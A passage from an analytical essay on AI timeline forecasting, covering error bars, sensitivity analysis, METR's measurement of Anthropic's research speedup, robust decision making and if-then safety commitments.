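| Convenience of a shared measure | Wide use of time horizons | Interview forecasters about why they use it and what they would lose by switching |
| Certainty trough | Scattered remarks | Ask makers, users and outsiders how large they think a model's error is |
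| Anchoring | No test with random numbers | Show each forecaster a visibly random year before asking for a date |

These studies needn't be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, an experimenter needs about 16/d² people in each. Detecting an effect as strong as those in Klein and colleagues' study would take about 16 people per group, and detecting one half that size would take about 64. Groups of 64 are large for a field this small, but the AI Digest survey attracted 421 people.

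Interviews with forecasters would be most useful before the dates they have forecast. MacKenzie and Spears relied most heavily on the quants they had met before the credit crisis, because hindsight might have influenced what later interviewees said. Many AI forecasts now point to 2027 or 2028, so researchers have a year or two to ask forecasters what they doubt about their models and why they keep using them.

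## What would be more robust?

People who have to act on AI timelines can't wait for those studies, but they can ask for better forecasts and make plans that depend less on the date. Both approaches still require extrapolation, because anyone who sets an error bar or decides how early to prepare has to assume something about how fast AI will improve.

### Error bars from past misses

Forecasters usually set the width of their ranges by judgement. They could instead base it on how far the same method has missed in the past, as Farmer and Lafond's formula does for technology costs.

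In March 2025, for example, the longest time horizon was about one hour, and METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. Extending that trend for 20 months gives a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings. METR had changed many of its tasks in the meantime, so the size of the error is approximate.

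A forecaster can use the size of that miss to set a range for the next forecast. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 1,270 hours in July 2028, another 20 months later. Allowing for an error of the same factor in either direction gives a range of 340 to 4,700 hours, or about two months to more than two years of human work.

One forecast error is a poor guide to the typical error, so a forecaster should repeat the test from many starting dates. But METR's data cover only about seven years, which is enough for four separate 20-month periods. The data on coding uplift are even more limited, because the survey figures that the AI Futures Project extrapolated covered only seven months.

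The calculation takes an afternoon, and its main drawback is that it gives a wider range, which is harder to quote. The best evidence for the method comes from forecasts of technology costs, where past errors predicted the size of later ones fairly well after a correction. The method still extrapolates, since it assumes future misses will be about as large as past ones. They could be much larger if AI research starts to speed itself up.

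### Several curves and a sensitivity analysis

Publishing forecasts from several curves shows readers which conclusions depend on the choice of curve. In an invented example, an AI company's benchmark index rose 10 points a year for several years and then 20 points in the last year. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Gain next year |
|---|---|
| The slope has doubled | 20 points |
| A one-time jump added 4 points, and the slope is 1.6 times as steep | 16 points |
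| A one-time jump added 10 points, and the slope hasn't changed | 10 points |

A similar question has come up about METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways and found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's assessment counts against a jump alone. Drawing extra curves takes almost no effort, but forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give each one, and the data are often not enough to determine those weights.

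A formal sensitivity analysis shows which inputs are most worth improving. The simplest version uses the waiting-time formula given earlier, which multiplies the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time. Suppose the horizon today is 27 hours, the threshold is 2,000 hours (about a working year) and the doubling time is five months. The wait is then 6.2 doublings, or 31 months. The next table shows a plausible error for each input and how far that error moves the date. If the errors are independent, the squares of these shifts add up to the square of the total error in the date.

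| Input | Typical error | Effect on the date | Share of total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon today | Factor of 2 | 5 months | 6% |
| Threshold | Factor of 10 | 17 months | 71% |
| Doubling time | 1.5 months | 9 months | 22% |

The forecast date for an Automated Coder has a typical error of about 20 months. Measuring today's time horizon perfectly would reduce that error only to 19 months, while halving the uncertainty in the horizon an Automated Coder needs, counted in doublings, would reduce it to 13. Based on these figures, researchers would improve the forecast more by studying what an Automated Coder needs than by timing more people on METR's tasks.

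The result of a sensitivity analysis depends on the ranges used, and even the fastest halving time Cotra knew of for algorithms was too slow. The analysis can direct attention to a weak input, but someone still has to research it.

### When agreement between methods means little

Combining forecasts is one of the best-supported remedies, since combinations did well in repeated rounds of the Makridakis competitions. Averaging works because the methods' separate errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that every method shares, which can make the methods agree on a wrong forecast.

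Suppose three methods forecast the same event and use the same projection of computing power. An error in that projection typically shifts all three dates by 12 months. Each method also has its own errors, which typically shift its date by five months.

| Quantity | Months |
|---|---|
| Typical error of one method, √(12² + 5²) | 13 |
| Typical scatter of the three dates around their average | 5 |
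| Error of the average, judged from that scatter, 5/√3 | 2.9 |
| Actual error of the average, √(12² + 5²/3) | 12.3 |

The three dates are close together, so a forecaster who judges by their agreement will think the average is accurate to within about three months. The true margin of error is more than four times as large. Adding a hundred more methods that use the same projection would not bring it below 12 months.

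The AI Futures Project's three anchors for the Automated Coder had this problem. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues called the anchors' agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign". Some encouragement was reasonable because the anchors come from different data, but all three included feedback from AI-assisted research, and METR's estimate soon cast doubt on that feedback. In the team's November forecasts, the filtered model and the extrapolation of automated research tasks both relied on data from Anthropic, so both would be wrong if those data were misleading.

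Forecasters can change a shared input to test whether it explains the agreement between methods. If all three dates move a year later and still agree, their agreement isn't evidence that the input is right. Combining methods that share fewer inputs would help more, although it takes more work and may produce dates that disagree, which would help readers judge the uncertainty.

### Measuring the speedup directly

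Forecasters could replace some guessed inputs with measurements. For example, the AI Futures Project's models calculated how much AI already speeds up AI research, but someone with access to an AI company can try to measure it.

METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

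METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
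| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The figure for all developers may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track broader ability.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of it, but called that guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

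Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, the company said it did so to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. This evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator who saw all of it might have reached a different number.

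The lack of bottleneck analysis matters most for timelines. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. A forecaster who wants to know whether growth will continue has to take that finding largely on trust.

METR's independence also had limits, most of which it disclosed. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

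Even so, the assessment improved on what was available before. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Adding unreleased models to the public ones on the graph made it much harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

Companies' measurements of themselves are a weaker substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little support for it. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research similarly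 doubts that a later survey's fourfold figure means that staff get as much done as if they had four times as many hours. In mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as before, but Anthropic itself calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity in *When AI builds itself*.

### From a measurement back to a forecast

METR measured Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026. To get a date from that rate, Cotra first worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to more than double for the overall pace to double. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

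Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiments are about equally important, the relationship is:

**speedup in labour = (speedup in algorithms)²**

This gives a range of 4 to 9. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and further progress takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two numbers are close, but Cotra's has a wide margin of error and the staff may be exaggerating, so the match is modest evidence at best.

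Superintelligence within a year follows only if this speedup keeps compounding. The measurement shows the current pace, but forecasters still have to extrapolate from it. A second assessment in 2027 would show whether the pace is still rising, and a series of assessments would eventually give forecasters a trend with known errors.

Such a series would be affordable. METR's assessment took about half a person-year of staff time, which is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. A permanent public body would cost more. IFP, an American think tank, proposes giving the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly so it can track the automation of AI research. IFP also wants AI companies to publish information on trends in that automation. Money would not solve the redaction problem, for which Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand to see the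 full report.

### Plans that don't need a date

Better measurement narrows the range of plausible dates, but it won't produce one date that everyone accepts. Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan without an agreed forecast. Lempert and Popper began developing it in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organisation. They had been working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, and neither problem had a model that everyone trusted. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that pursuing predictions can be counterproductive for problems like climate change.

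An ordinary analysis predicts the future and then looks for the best plan. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions, and record how each plan performs.
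3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.
4. The decision-makers change the plan to deal with those failures, or decide that the fix isn't worth its cost, and repeat the process.

One of their cases is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water and didn't consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 simulated futures, and it failed in about 120. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate.

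The plan's costs were high only when three things happened together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Any one alone did little harm, so a planner who tested them one at a time could have concluded that the plan was safe.

RAND then tried an adaptive version, in which the agency would take the same early actions, compare projected supply and demand every five years, and do more if the gap passed a set limit. This cut failures by about three quarters, to about 30, without a better climate forecast. Adding some early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years reduced failures to 25, and the agency chose that option.

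In the second case, the US Congress had to renew or drop a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, after a large attack, Congress would pay nothing to owners without insurance. RAND varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the amount Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under most combinations. Congress renewed it, though it's unclear how much RAND's analysis affected the vote.

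The evidence that the method works is only suggestive. The people who developed it chose and wrote up both cases. The fall from 120 failures to 25 happened in a simulation, which can't show that the region ended up with cheaper water than it would have under ordinary planning. The method also takes a lot of work, including building a model and holding workshops with the people affected.

Lempert and colleagues' method is attractive for AI timelines because it uses a model to work out what follows from a set of assumptions, so the model can be useful even to people who distrust its best estimate. Forecasters could run the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model this way, varying the bend in the time-horizon trend and the threshold for the Automated Coder together to see which combinations leave a safety plan unfinished.

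A timeline model produces dates, so an analyst would still need to model what each plan achieves by those dates and to define failure. The agency could define failure as a 20% cost overrun, but people in AI policy disagree about what counts as failure. Lifland's team might see a loss of control after too little caution as the worst outcome, while Narayanan and Kapoor would also count needless restrictions on development as a serious failure.

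### Two plans and their regrets

One way to compare plans without choosing a date is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan in the same future:

**regret = result of the best plan in that future − result of the chosen plan**

Suppose a safety organisation has a fixed budget. Under a sprint plan it spends everything in two years. Under a staged plan it spends half in two years and keeps the rest for later. The results, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

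| Plan | Result if AI comes early | Result if AI comes late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Staged | 70 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The staged plan never falls more than 30 points short of the best choice, while the sprint could fall 60 short. Someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret would therefore choose the staged plan, and could do so without assigning a probability to either future. Readers who share Ma's doubt that any plan suits every timeline can still use this comparison to see which plan has the smaller worst-case shortfall.

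The cautious rule ignores probabilities, which can lower the average score when a forecaster does know something about them. The sprint scores better on average if the chance of an early date is above two thirds. If that chance is 80%, the sprint averages 86 and the staged plan 74, so the cautious rule's choice of the staged plan loses 12 points.

Choosing which futures to include also brings forecasting back in. Suppose we add a third future, in which AI arrives within six months, and the sprint scores 70 there while the staged plan scores 0. The staged plan's largest regret is then 70, and the sprint becomes the safer choice. Whether a six-month timeline belongs in the table depends on how fast AI is improving, which people will judge partly by looking at trends.

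### If-then commitments

Under its adaptive plan, the water agency waited until it had measured a gap before spending more. AI companies have adopted a similar idea, often called an if-then commitment, under which a company must have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. People who expect that capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2045 can both support the rule, because it requires little of companies until the capability is close.

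Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework of this kind, in September 2023. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, and three of the revisions took effect within ten weeks that spring and summer. Frequent revision can keep a policy up to date with the technology, but it also lets a company change a commitment before having to meet it.

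The policy's threshold for AI research is an example of such a commitment. Anthropic meets it if the company observes that AI has doubled the pace of progress, or expects that it will.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With an uncertainty as large as METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet the public wording clearly ruled out a factor of two.

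METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment concluding that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it declared the threshold met. Its filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), explains that the decision depended on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the company's direction. But if-then commitments were meant to wait for observed capabilities, and Anthropic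 acted on an extrapolation.

Anthropic was still developing its response when it declared the threshold met. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that an October roadmap had promised a policy on the pace of development by mid-January, about nine weeks after the declaration.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is some evidence that a company will accept a commercial cost when it thinks progress is too fast. It's weaker evidence that the written commitment caused the pause. A pause in releases also addresses a different problem from the one the threshold measures, because a company can use models internally to speed up its research whether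 or not it sells them.

Anthropic's chief executive has ruled out going much further alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Tom's Hardware reported that in June the company said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, arguing that a halt by one company would just change who leads. This is a real weakness of voluntary if-then commitments, because companies have the most to lose by keeping them when competition is fiercest.

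Amodei's proposed legislation includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Laws would bind competitors too, and inside evaluators would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company judges its own threshold. But to enforce a speed limit, a regulator would have to measure speed by choosing a capability index, fitting a trend to past progress and deciding how much faster is too fast. The same choices made METR's estimate range from 1.1 to 2.9.

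### How early to set the trigger

Anthropic had a good reason to act on expectations. Safeguards take time to build, so a commitment that waits until a dangerous capability appears will be late. The trigger has to come earlier, and how much earlier depends on the growth rate:

**trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)**

Suppose a company measures capability by time horizon and needs 12 months to prepare. Its trigger for starting should be 30% of the dangerous level if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 10% if it doubles every 3.6 months.

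A company that assumes the slower rate when the faster one holds gets only 6.2 months of warning. If its assessment takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, it has less than four months left for a job that takes twelve. The water agency could check its trigger every five years because demand for water changes slowly, but time horizons growing at the faster rate would increase about 100,000-fold over the same period.

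The dangerous level is also a guess, as it is in every model that extrapolates to a threshold. If the true level is ten times lower than the company thinks, and horizons double every 3.6 months, the company loses its entire year of preparation. Tests may not reveal the mistake in time, because Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

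Setting the trigger low protects against these errors but can make the company act too early. If it sets the trigger at 10% of the dangerous level and growth turns out to be slow, it gets 23 months of warning and puts its safeguards in place almost a year before it needs them. That may be a reasonable precaution for security measures or extra testing. But halting development a year early is a big enough sacrifice that the company would have to estimate how likely the faster rate is, and the obvious evidence to use is the recent trend.
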